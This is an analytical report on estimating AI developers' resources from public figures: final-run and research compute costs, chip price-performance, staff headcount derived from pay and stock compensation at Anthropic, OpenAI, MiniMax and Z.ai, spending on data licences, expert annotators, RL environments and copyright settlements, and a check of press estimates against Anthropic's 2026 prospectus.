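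The right comparison for the $5.6 million cost of V3's final run is the cost of another company's final run. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 cost about $480 million, or 86 times as much, but that total covers several models. Comparing V3's final run with OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute would instead give a ratio of almost 900. If V3's final run took between 10% and 23% of DeepSeek's research compute, as final runs did at the other three companies, that research compute would have cost roughly $25 million to $58 million at rental prices.

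None of this shows how many chips DeepSeek has. The report gives the size of one cluster, and a company can own many chips it didn't use for a particular model. Outside estimates of its fleet must rely on other evidence, such as chip deliveries to DeepSeek and its parent, the investment firm High-Flyer, and judgements about how well American export controls have worked. Such an estimate can be far larger than 2,048 chips without contradicting the $5.6 million figure.

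### What a dollar buys in different years

Chips improve faster than their prices rise, so spending in different years isn't directly comparable. Epoch AI divided the total peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% range of 36% to 66%. In the unadjusted dollars that companies report, it grew by 45% a year.

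Performance per dollar rose only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. The following amounts show what $1 billion (in 2025 dollars) of chip purchases bought, calculated from Epoch's quarterly figures and its 2025 price of $26,000 for an H100.

| Year of purchase | Chips bought for $1 billion | Compared with 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 34,000 H100e | 1.0 |
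| 2024 | About 42,000 H100e | 1.2 |
| 2025 | About 80,000 H100e | 2.35 |

A company that spent $1 billion on chips in 2023 and $2 billion in 2025 therefore bought about 4.7 times as much computing in 2025 as in 2023. The 49% trend gives nearly the same result over these two years, but it would have greatly overestimated the gain in computing per dollar over 2024 alone.

These prices cover only chips, and they include Google's and Amazon's own designs at roughly cost, so a company that rents those chips gets less compute for its money. Servers, buildings and power have not become cheaper at the same rate, so the 49% figure does not apply to a whole data centre.

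Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* provides a rough check. Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 1.43, or 43% more training compute per dollar each year, which is close to the purchase trend.

Renting an H100, by contrast, became more expensive during 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that the price rose from just under $2 an hour in January to nearly $3 by August. At $2 an hour, $1 billion rents 57,000 H100s for a year, and at $3 it rents 38,000. A forecaster who assumed that rented compute per dollar also grew by 45% a year would have predicted a rise when it fell.

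Sources differ on the size of the increase. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) says H100 rents had risen 54% and H200 rents 143% since the start of the year, while Asianet Newsable reported 35% and 160% from the same data. Asianet also gives a range of 9% to 143%, but as a comparison with the prices expected if chips lost value steadily over six years. The Russian article's lowest and highest figures are also 9% and 143%, so they may come from that comparison and be misreported as the rise since January.

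By December there were signs of a reversal. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* relays a report in which an executive at one company said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40% within weeks. Another executive described a fall of up to 20% since October. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* adds that the main price indices were still fairly stable, although their data come mostly from smaller cloud companies. It would be premature to build a large fall into a 2027 forecast, but a forecaster should at least test a lower price.

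### From compute to capability

Even an exact figure for a company's training compute wouldn't show how good its models are. Companies differ in how much capability they get from the same number of operations, and methods improve over time. One way to express this is

effective compute = training FLOP × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency comes from better model designs, data and training methods. Outsiders can estimate FLOP from the number of chips and how long they run, but they usually learn about algorithmic efficiency only after a company has released a model.

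*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million chip-hours to train, 11 times as many as V3. Llama's results were similar or worse, even though Meta used H100s, which have faster links than DeepSeek's H800s. Part of the 11-fold difference comes from factors other than better algorithms. V3 was trained in 8-bit format, which gets more operations out of each chip-hour, and it came out later, so DeepSeek could learn from others' work. But the difference is large enough that we can infer little about whose models are better from a twofold difference between two companies' fleets.

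A larger final training run does not always produce a more capable model, even within one company. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks such as coding.

The reason is that developers changed how they train their models. Until 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Then researchers found ways to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performed as well as one with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the old post-training.

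OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Epoch also expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, because if a developer keeps multiplying its post-training compute, that compute soon becomes a large part of the total.

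OpenAI's spending on research compute was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5, including experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. Research compute seems to be a better indicator of a company's effort than the compute used in final training runs, because it also includes the work of finding methods that reduce the compute those runs need. Its drawback is that nobody can predict which experiments will succeed.

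What counts as part of a training run is also becoming less clear. If a large model writes the training data for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the smaller model's total should include the compute used to train the large one. Including it could change which of two models has the higher total, even though neither model's capabilities would change.

A company's chip fleet limits how large a training run it can complete in a given time. If OpenAI had put the whole research half of its end-2025 fleet into one 90-day run at 17% utilisation, the run would have used about 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A claim that it had trained a model with 10^28 FLOP in that time would be hard to believe. A company with 20 times another's research compute can test many more ideas at a realistic scale, which should give it an advantage over several years.

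It is much harder to infer how long the advantage lasts. Most research compute goes into finding out what works, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns this could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. A forecast based on resources is therefore more useful for estimating when some company could first afford a given amount of training than for estimating how far behind its competitors will be.

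## From pay and headcount to research staff

Companies need people as well as chips to run experiments. If a company publishes its headcount, an analyst only has to estimate what share of its employees do research:

research staff = headcount × research share

If it publishes only what it spends on staff, the analyst has to estimate the headcount first:

headcount = (staff cost − stock-based compensation) ÷ cash cost per employee

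Stock-based compensation is pay in shares or options. It comes out of the calculation because its size depends heavily on the company's share price.

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026), in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, cite a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries in 2024. For 2025, they estimate an average base salary of $310,000 plus about 40% in benefits, or $434,000 per employee. Dividing the 2024 salary total by the 2025 cost per employee gives about 1,600 employees.

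OpenAI grew from about 3,000 employees in mid-2025 to 4,000 at the end of the year. Extending that growth rate backwards gives about 1,700 in mid-2024, close to the estimate from pay. But if the $700 million excludes benefits, it should be divided by $310,000, which raises the pay estimate to almost 2,300.

### Evidence about pay and roles

The $310,000 comes from filings for H-1B visas, which American employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. Salaries in OpenAI's filings ranged from $150,000 to $685,000. On levels.fyi, where workers report their own pay, the range was $144,275 to $1,274,139. The top figure is probably higher there because some people include their shares.

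| Source | What it provides | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | Headcount, staff cost and sometimes staff by function | "Research and development" includes product engineers |
| Visa wage filings | Base salaries by job | Omit shares and bonuses, and cover only foreign staff |
| Job listings | Pay ranges and the departments that are hiring | Describe new jobs, not existing staff |
| Professional-network profiles | Rough counts by role and previous employer | Miss people without profiles, and job titles are vague |

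Visa holders are more likely than other employees to be engineers or researchers, so their average salary may be higher than the company-wide average. At OpenAI and Anthropic, researchers and engineers often share the title "member of technical staff", so counting only people with "research" in their title would miss many researchers.

The research share is usually the weakest input. Sevilla and colleagues assume that 40% of OpenAI's staff costs go to running its products and 60% to research and development (R&D). They based this split on how OpenAI divides its compute, and they call the 40% their best guess. Applying the 60% to headcount gives 2,400 R&D staff at the end of 2025. An R&D share of 40% would give 1,600, and 75% would give 3,000. Even a correct R&D share includes people who build apps and internal tools, so fewer people study how to train better models.

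### How share pay enters the accounts

AI companies often pay staff in restricted stock units (RSUs), which typically take four years of service to turn into shares. Accountants value RSUs at the share price on the grant date, spread that value over the years of service, and don't change it when the share price moves. Stock options let an employee buy shares at a fixed price, and accountants use a pricing model to estimate their value at the grant date.

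A rising valuation can therefore increase the pay bill even if the company hires nobody. Investors paid $14.10 for an Anthropic share in September 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026. Suppose a company with those share prices gives each of its 1,000 employees 40,000 RSUs, vesting over four years. (For simplicity, this ignores any discount on employees' shares.)

| | Granted at $14.10 | Granted at $58.90 |
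|---|---|---|
| Value of one employee's grant | $564,000 | $2.36 million |
| Yearly expense per employee | $141,000 | $589,000 |
| Yearly expense for 1,000 employees | $141 million | $589 million |

The company could avoid the increase by granting fewer shares at the higher price. The recorded expense for each employee also depends on when the shares were granted. When the shares trade at $83, the accounts still show an expense of $141,000 a year for someone who received the first grant, although the full grant is then worth $3.3 million.

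Some private companies add a second condition, that the RSUs turn into shares only if the company lists. The company records no expense for them until it lists, when it records the expense for all the work employees have already done.

Suppose an employee receives RSUs worth $400,000, a quarter of which vest each year, and the company lists after one year. American accounting rules treat each quarter of such an award separately. The employee has earned all of the first quarter, half of the second, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth:

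$100,000 + $50,000 + $33,000 + $25,000 = $208,000

The accounts show no expense for this award the day before the listing and $208,000 the day after.

Most of Anthropic's RSUs require four years of service as well as the listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*. The company had recorded no expense for them by 30 June 2026. If it had listed that day, it would have recorded $2.9 billion at once. A further $23.7 billion remained to be recorded over an average of about 2.1 years, plus $3.1 billion for other awards. Since Anthropic listed in November, its accounts for the last quarter of 2026 should show a jump in pay expense unrelated to hiring.

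The value of employees' existing holdings is even less useful for estimating headcount. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise prices, which averaged $2.89 a share. That is about $18.5 million for each current employee, but it built up over years of share price growth, so it isn't annual pay. The $4.66 billion that shareholders received in Anthropic's April 2026 tender offer isn't a measure of pay either.

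### Anthropic's staff

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, as IBTimes UK reports from the prospectus. Headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September 2026, so it must have been around 1,960 in September 2025. A smooth curve through these three figures gives the average headcount for each half-year, which can be compared with the stock-based compensation that NDTV Profit reports.

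| | January to June 2025 | January to June 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average headcount (estimate) | 1,200 | 3,300 | 2.7-fold |
| Stock-based compensation | $286 million | $2.2 billion | 7.7-fold |
| Per employee, at a yearly rate | $470,000 | $1.35 million | 2.9-fold |

Hiring explains less than half of the growth, even on a logarithmic scale. An analyst who assumed that share-based pay per employee had stayed the same would have estimated more than 9,000 employees in the first half of 2026, almost three times the actual number.

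The coverage of the prospectus doesn't give Anthropic's cash pay, but subtracting other known costs from its operating expenses sets an upper limit.

| January to June 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Operating expenses | $16.98 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | −$8.95 billion |
| Year-on-year increase in partner fees and marketing | −$2.97 billion |
| Stock-based compensation | −$2.2 billion |
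| Upper limit on cash pay | $2.86 billion |

The upper limit is about $1.75 million per employee per year. Actual cash pay must be much lower, because the $2.86 billion also covers offices, lawyers, data and all other remaining costs. Business Standard's totals for 2025 leave $5.32 billion after compute, or more than $3 million for each of about 1,600 employees, which is an even looser limit because fewer costs have been deducted.

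If Anthropic's cash cost per employee matches the $434,000 estimated for OpenAI, Anthropic spent about $0.7 billion on cash pay in the half-year. Adding share pay brings the total to $2.9 billion, or roughly $1.8 million per employee at an annual rate. That total would be 17% of operating expenses, which is plausible compared with 15% at MiniMax and 23% at Z.ai. It excludes the RSUs that Anthropic had not yet begun to expense, so the economic cost of its staff was higher.

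The third-quarter charge of about $2 billion for matching donations can also distort pay estimates. An analyst who treated everything except compute and partner fees as pay would overstate pay for that quarter by more than $400,000 per employee because of this charge.

The coverage doesn't break down Anthropic's staff by function either, and much of the hiring has been for work other than research. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) describes Anthropic's plans to triple its international staff that year and expand its applied AI team fivefold, both to meet customer demand.

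If 60% of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 worked in R&D, along with 40% of those added since, the company would have had about 2,300 R&D employees in September 2026, or 44% of its staff. The 60% and 40% are guesses. An overall R&D share of 35% to 60% would give 1,900 to 3,200 employees.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that yearly revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to more than $6.6 million in twelve months. The ratio rose because sales grew much faster than headcount. It doesn't help to estimate the research share because it counts all employees equally, whatever their jobs.

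### Pay at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai

OpenAI awarded its employees $6 billion in shares in 2025, according to Sevilla and colleagues. It had about 3,000 employees on average that year, which gives about $2 million each. Dividing by the 4,000 employees it had at the end of the year gives $1.5 million, but the average headcount is a better basis because OpenAI made the awards over the whole year. It is unclear whether the $6 billion is the full value of new grants or the expense for the year, and for a fast-growing company these can differ greatly.

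Epoch AI's staff cost figures for MiniMax and Z.ai also include share-based pay. According to the companies' prospectuses, MiniMax had 385 employees in September 2025 and Z.ai had 883 in June 2025, with about 74% of employees in R&D at each.

| | Staff cost at a yearly rate | Employees | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $7.3 billion (estimate) | 3,000 | $2.4 million |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $5.8 billion (estimate) | 3,300 | $1.8 million |
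| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $64 million | 385 | $166,000 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $144 million | 883 | $163,000 |

A million dollars a year pays for about six employees at MiniMax or Z.ai, but less than half the cost of one at OpenAI. Dividing Z.ai's staff cost by OpenAI's cost per employee would therefore give an estimate of 60 employees for Z.ai.

OpenAI's total cost per employee is fifteen times that of the Chinese companies, mostly because of the shares it gives staff. Its cash cost of $434,000 per employee is only about 2.6 times their total cost. The fifteenfold difference therefore mostly reflects how highly investors value OpenAI, and isn't a good measure of how local wages differ.

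### Meta's offers and the Scale AI deal

In 2025 Meta offered a few AI researchers far more than any of these averages. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer told employees that only a small number of senior people were getting offers that large, and that the money was not all a signing bonus. Both executives had a motive to slant their accounts, but neither was describing what an ordinary researcher earns.

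Suppose Meta hired 50 people on packages of $100 million each, spread over four years. This would add $1.25 billion a year to its staff costs. A forecaster who assumed $1 million per researcher would infer 1,250 new researchers instead of 50. Subtracting packages like these from the total first and counting those people separately avoids this error.

Companies also pay for people through deals that never appear as staff costs. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to lead its AI work and brought some colleagues with him. The deal valued Scale at $29 billion, while investors had valued it at $13.8 billion a year earlier.

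At the earlier valuation, Meta's stake was worth about $6.8 billion, which leaves $7.5 billion for everything else, including the people. That is a rough estimate rather than a maximum. If Scale had grown since its last round, the stake was worth more and Meta paid less for the people. But the deal may have reduced the stake's value, since Google and OpenAI reportedly cut back their business with Scale once a competitor owned nearly half of it. Meta may also have been paying for better access to Scale's data.

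The $7.5 billion went to Scale's shareholders, including investors and employees who stayed, so the people who moved to Meta did not receive all of it. This makes it a poor measure of Wang's pay. Adding it to Meta's yearly staff cost and dividing by a normal salary would be even worse, because it would overcount researchers by thousands.

Google's 2024 deal with the chatbot company Character.AI raises the same problem. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology, and the founders and about 30 employees joined Google. If the licence was worth little to Google, it paid nearly all of the money for the people, an average of about $90 million each, though most of that value was probably in one or two of them.

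A very large offer is good evidence that an employer badly wanted someone, but weaker evidence of how good that person is. The offer may also reflect a rival's bid, the unvested shares the person would give up by leaving, or how far behind the employer thinks it is. Meta, for example, had more reason to pay for experienced people than a company that already employed them.

Average pay is even less informative, since it rises with the share price even if the staff don't change. Sevilla and colleagues also consider it debatable whether very high packages for technical staff will last. What a research team's members have worked on before and whether they stay are better evidence of its quality.

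### Compute per researcher

Dividing research compute by the number of R&D staff gives compute per person. The table assumes that R&D staff were 60% of employees at OpenAI and 45% at Anthropic. Anthropic's annual compute figure is double the minimum of $5.93 billion that Tom's Hardware estimates for half a year of training, research and internal use.

| | Research compute per year | R&D staff | Compute per R&D employee | Research compute per dollar of total staff cost |
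|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $9 billion | 1,800 | $4.9 million | $1.20 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2026 | $11.9 billion | 1,500 | $8.1 million | $2.00 |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $189 million | 284 | $670,000 | $3.00 |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $366 million | 657 | $560,000 | $2.50 |

At $2 per H100e-hour, Anthropic's figure would pay for about 460 H100e running all year per R&D employee, and Z.ai's would pay for about 32. Yet the Chinese companies spend more on research compute per dollar of pay. Their researchers have less compute each mainly because the same budget employs many more people in China, while chips cost about the same.

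These averages don't show how much compute a typical researcher can use, because a few large training runs take up many of the chips and the staff not working on those runs share the rest. A company whose compute grows faster than its staff may be running larger experiments, or it may be short of people with good ideas to test.

AI agents complicate the ratio because they do work employees used to do, but their cost appears in the compute bill. Mint reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Research did not necessarily speed up by the same factor, because much of the code may be of little value, and experiments still have to wait for chips and for people to interpret the results.

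Anthropic does expect a large effect on research. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the company warns in its amended prospectus that it may soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". thezvi interprets automating AI research as the company's core business plan. The prospectus warning is a forecast based on internal estimates and expectations for future models, not a measured increase in speed.

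Counting agents as employees doesn't solve the problem. Sacra describes a project in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens to search biological datasets for 21 hours and helped to identify an enzyme system. At Sacra's listed prices for the Opus 5.5 model, those tokens would cost between $840 and $4,200, depending on the mix of input and output tokens. An employee who costs $434,000 a year in cash costs about $1,700 per working day, so the tokens would cost no more than two or three days of one employee's time, and it would be wrong to count the project as the work of 950 researchers.

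A forecaster can avoid this by keeping the human headcount and the compute bill as they are, and making a separate assumption about how much agents speed up the work. The forecaster then has to subtract the chips that run the agents from the compute available for experiments. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 H100e for research, and agents use 20,000 of those H100e to make each researcher 1.5 times as productive. The forecast should use the equivalent of 1,500 researchers with 80,000 H100e for their experiments. Using 1,500 researchers and the full 100,000 H100e would count the agents' chips twice.

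## What spending on data buys

Besides chips and staff, an AI developer needs training data. It can copy much of this from the web for free. Its spending on data goes to licences for published text and media, work by annotators and experts, simulated tasks for reinforcement learning, and legal settlements with people whose work it used without permission.

Data rarely has its own line in the accounts, so an analyst has to guess where it is. The table gives the likely places.

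| What the money buys | Likely place in the accounts | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | R&D, sometimes spread over the contract's term | Part of the payment may be in credits |
| Annotators and experts | R&D, as an outside service | They aren't employees, so staff costs exclude them |
| Simulated tasks | R&D | If the developer builds them itself, the cost is pay |
| Settlements | A one-off legal charge | It may fall years after the company used the data |

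Anthropic's accounts limit how much it could have spent on data. Its cash pay in the first half of 2026 was at most $2.86 billion and probably about $0.7 billion. The difference leaves roughly $2.2 billion for data, offices, lawyers and everything else. Anthropic therefore spent at most about a quarter as much on data as on compute, and probably far less.

### Licences

Kandpal and Raffel (2025) report in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* that AI developers have signed licensing agreements with Reddit, the image library Shutterstock, and publishers including The Atlantic, Vox Media and Wiley. Shutterstock's 2023 agreement with OpenAI runs for six years.

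Most sellers don't publish their prices, but two examples from 2024 give an idea of the scale. OpenAI's deal with the newspaper owner News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's products. Reddit disclosed licences worth $203 million in total, with terms of two to three years.

The headline figures for data deals, like those for compute contracts, cover several years. News Corp's deal comes to about $50 million a year, which is what Anthropic spent on compute every half day in the third quarter of 2026. Reddit's licences are worth between $68 million and $102 million a year across all its customers. Some of these agreements also let the developer show the publisher's articles to users, so not all of the money is for training data.

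### Annotators and experts

Annotators label examples, write sample answers and grade a model's output. Developers increasingly want doctors, lawyers and scientists for this work, and usually hire them through a supplier.

The best recent figures are for one such supplier, Mercor. The Information reported that it had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (relayed in 茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Mercor's competitors are of similar size, or were until recently. In 2024, Surge AI reportedly had revenue of more than $1 billion and Scale AI, in which Meta later bought a 49% stake, about $870 million.

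Mercor's headline number is larger. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports a run rate of $2 billion a year, double the figure four months earlier, and adds that contractors receive 60% to 70% of what customers pay. Starting from the $2 billion would greatly overstate what developers had spent on experts:

- Actual revenue for the half-year was $614 million.
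- Foundation model companies paid about $559 million of it.
- About two thirds of that, or $373 million, went to the people doing the work.

Together, those developers therefore paid Mercor less than a tenth of what Anthropic spent on research compute and internal use in the same six months.

One of the growth figures looks wrong. 茄子 gives Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 as 70% higher than a year earlier and also higher than in the whole of 2025. Both can be true only if Mercor earned at least $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second, which is hard to believe of a company growing this fast. The 70% may be growth over the second half of 2025 instead.

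Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. Its chief executive writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that the company now sells the same services to large companies outside AI. Mercor expects foundation model companies to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, so its total revenue will become a worse guide to what AI developers spend.

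### From dollars to expert hours

The supplier keeps part of what the developer pays, so the conversion needs its gross margin as well as an hourly rate:

hours = spending × (1 − supplier's gross margin) ÷ hourly pay

Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter of 2026. For pay, Kandpal and Raffel cite a 2023 range of about $1 to $50 an hour across all kinds of annotation. At the top of that range, $100 million buys

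$100 million × 0.67 ÷ $50 = 1.34 million hours

That is 670 people working full time for a year, at 2,000 hours each. Ignoring the supplier's margin would have given 1,000 people.

| Hourly pay | Hours for $100 million | People working full time for a year |
|---|---|---|
| $10, a general annotator | 6.7 million | 3,350 |
| $50, the top of the 2023 range | 1.34 million | 670 |
| $100, a specialist (assumed) | 670,000 | 335 |

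If half the money went to general annotators at $10 an hour and half to specialists at $100 an hour, the general annotators would work 91% of the hours. Total hours are therefore a poor measure of what the developer got, since the developer pays specialists ten times as much for work that general annotators can't do.

Outlook Business reports that Mercor pays contractors more than $4 million a day. At $50 an hour, that buys 80,000 hours of work, or 10,000 people working eight hours each. At $100 an hour, it buys the work of 5,000 people. Mercor employs only about 400 full-time staff, so its headcount can't be used for this estimate.

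The margin matters less than the pay, but it could change a long-term forecast. Mercor expects its margin to reach 56% by 2030. If it does and pay stays the same, $100 million will buy a third fewer hours than it did in mid-2026.

### Simulated tasks

Reinforcement learning requires an environment where the model can act, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program or a software project with a bug in it. One environment can support hundreds of tasks.

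Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers about prices. Most tasks sell for $200 to $2,000, and a very complex programming task can cost $20,000, though that is rare. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, while a faithful copy of a product like Slack can cost $300,000. A customer who wants exclusive use pays four to five times as much, so the same budget may buy very different numbers of tasks.

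The largest reported budget is Anthropic's: in September 2025 The Information reported that the company had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year, growing three- to fivefold into 2026. Starting from $50 million, that growth would bring annual spending to between $150 million and $250 million.

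The two may not conflict, because Wing VC, an investor, looked at suppliers that focus on coding and computer use, while Anthropic could be buying other kinds of tasks or building its own. Anthropic may also have spent less than it discussed spending.

The cost of using the tasks gives another check. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that developers spend about $2,400 of compute on each task during training. If the whole $1 billion went on tasks, Anthropic's bill would look like this:

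| Price per task | Tasks for $1 billion | Compute to train on them |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 5 million | $12 billion |
| $2,000 | 500,000 | $1.2 billion |

The first row would use about all of Anthropic's research compute at its rate in the first half of 2026, which is implausible. Either the company bought mostly expensive tasks or it spent well under $1 billion. Mechanize has a commercial reason to argue that cheap tasks waste compute, but this conclusion holds unless its figure is several times too high.

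Adding an environment budget to the revenue of the expert suppliers would count some dollars twice, because Mercor, Surge and others now sell environments too.

### Anthropic's copyright settlement

The largest known payment connected with training data is Anthropic's $1.5 billion legal settlement, which bought the company no data. Three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. The company agreed to the settlement in September 2025, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026.

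The court had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception to copyright, and that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But it did not extend fair use to the pirated copies, as Reason's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Settlement Sets a Bad Precedent* (2026) explains. The settlement covers nearly 500,000 books, at about $3,000 each before legal fees.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Cleared By Federal Judge In $1.5B Copyright Settlement* reports that the authors gave up their claims over past downloading and training, but that Anthropic received no licence for the future and must destroy the files it took from the pirate libraries. The $3,000 per book is therefore the price of a legal claim. If buying and scanning a book costs $20 (an invented figure), the same 500,000 books would have cost $10 million.

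Treating the $1.5 billion as a yearly data budget would also get the timing wrong. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, Anthropic paid $300 million in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion at the end of June 2026. US accounting rules normally require a company to record such a loss once it is probable and the amount is known, so Anthropic probably recorded the whole sum as an expense in 2025.

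If Anthropic's 2025 spending included the full $1.5 billion settlement, the settlement made up 28% of the $5.32 billion the company spent on everything except compute, using Business Standard's totals. An analyst who treated that $5.32 billion as normal annual spending on staff and data would start $1.5 billion too high. Removing the settlement also lowers the ceiling on 2025 pay from about $3.3 million per employee to $2.4 million.

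More settlements may follow. Some authors opted out and sued separately, and music publishers, Canadian news publishers and Reddit have cases pending. In its prospectus, Anthropic defends its acquisition and use of training data as fair use but warns investors about the risk (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*). It seems best to model these cases as occasional losses of uncertain size, separate from the data budget.

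### What the text would cost if its authors were paid

Kandpal and Raffel tried to price the text that developers take for free. For 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, they estimated the cost of hiring people to write an equally large dataset from scratch.

cost = words ÷ words written per hour × hourly wage

The estimate uses deliberately low inputs. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, with no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to $2.14 per thousand words, or $150 for a novel. At this rate the Encyclopaedia Britannica would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million to produce.

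Even so, the text cost more than the training for every model they studied, usually by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. As a rough check on the V3 figure, counting each of the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens as a word gives $31.7 billion, about 5,700 times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for the final run. A token is usually shorter than a word, so $24 billion would be a closer estimate.

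Kandpal and Raffel also compared the cost of the text with the revenue of ten developers. The cost exceeded 10% of a year's revenue at eight of them and a full year's revenue at three. They conclude that developers ought to pay for the text, perhaps through royalties. Royalties would rise with sales, so they would probably appear in cost of revenue and reduce gross margins.

The paper itself discusses two objections to compulsory payment. The first is that a programmer who learns something from a blog post and earns a promotion doesn't owe the blogger a share of the raise, and a model arguably learns from text in a similar way. The fair use ruling in Anthropic's case, which came after the paper, gives this some legal support. The second is that compulsory payment could leave training to the few companies that can afford it.

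For a forecaster, the bigger problem is that nobody would pay this price. The text already exists, and its owners can sell the same copy to several developers, so they might accept far less than it would cost to write it again. A developer facing such a bill would also use less text. Kandpal and Raffel cite research showing that a model can train on the same data four times with little loss, which would cut the bill by up to three quarters. Their estimate is useful for measuring how much unpaid work the models depend on and how exposed developers would be if the law changed, but not for predicting what developers will spend.

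### Data that models write

Developers pay for model-written training text through the compute bill, so it adds nothing to spending on licences or annotators.

Training data written by a model can be very cheap. In the experiments in *LLM2LLM* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote extra training examples for a smaller model, and the most expensive set cost $3.64. In the longest experiment, the examples cost $2.19, and training and testing the smaller model took 32 hours on four Nvidia A100 chips, or 128 chip-hours.

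Model-written text also costs much less than human writing at a larger scale. Opus 5.5 output sells for about $20 per million tokens, according to Sacra's figures. If serving it costs Anthropic's average of 15% of the price, the company spends about $3 to generate a million tokens and about $4 million to generate a trillion words. Paying people to write a trillion words would cost $2.1 billion even at Kandpal and Raffel's rate. If the developer rejected nine out of every ten words the model wrote, a trillion usable words would still cost about $40 million.

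Bought data can multiply this way too. Barber and Denain found that developers save a model's successful attempts at a simulated task and use them as training examples. The task appears in the accounts as a purchase of perhaps $1,000, and the cost of producing the examples is included in the compute bill.

Some of the money paid to data suppliers is spent on compute. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on its employees' salaries. A developer whose data spending falls may therefore be using more data than before, with models doing work that it used to pay annotators for.

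## How close outside estimates have come

We can now check some outside estimates of Anthropic's finances against the prospectus the company published in October 2026. The most detailed figures for 2025 came from The Information, which reported Anthropic's own projections that December. Epoch AI used that reporting to divide the year's expenses between compute and everything else.

| | Press-based figure | Prospectus | Error |
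|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, 2024 | $2.5 billion | About $2.4 billion | Small |
| Compute, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
| Compute, April to June 2026 | About $6 billion | $5.56 billion | 8% too high |
| All expenses, 2025 | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |
| Expenses other than compute, 2025 | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | 45% too low |

Business Standard gives no total for 2024, but reports that compute spending rose threefold from 2024 to 2025. Anything from 2.5 to 3.5 times would round to three, so the 2024 bill was between $2.1 billion and $2.9 billion. The press figure is near the middle of that range. The 2025 press figure may have fallen short partly because it covered only cloud computing, while Anthropic's total also includes energy and equipment leases.

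All three compute figures were within about 10% of the filed ones. Their accuracy is due more to the quality of the leaks than to skill at estimating, because the 2025 figures came from Anthropic's own projections, made when the year was nearly over.

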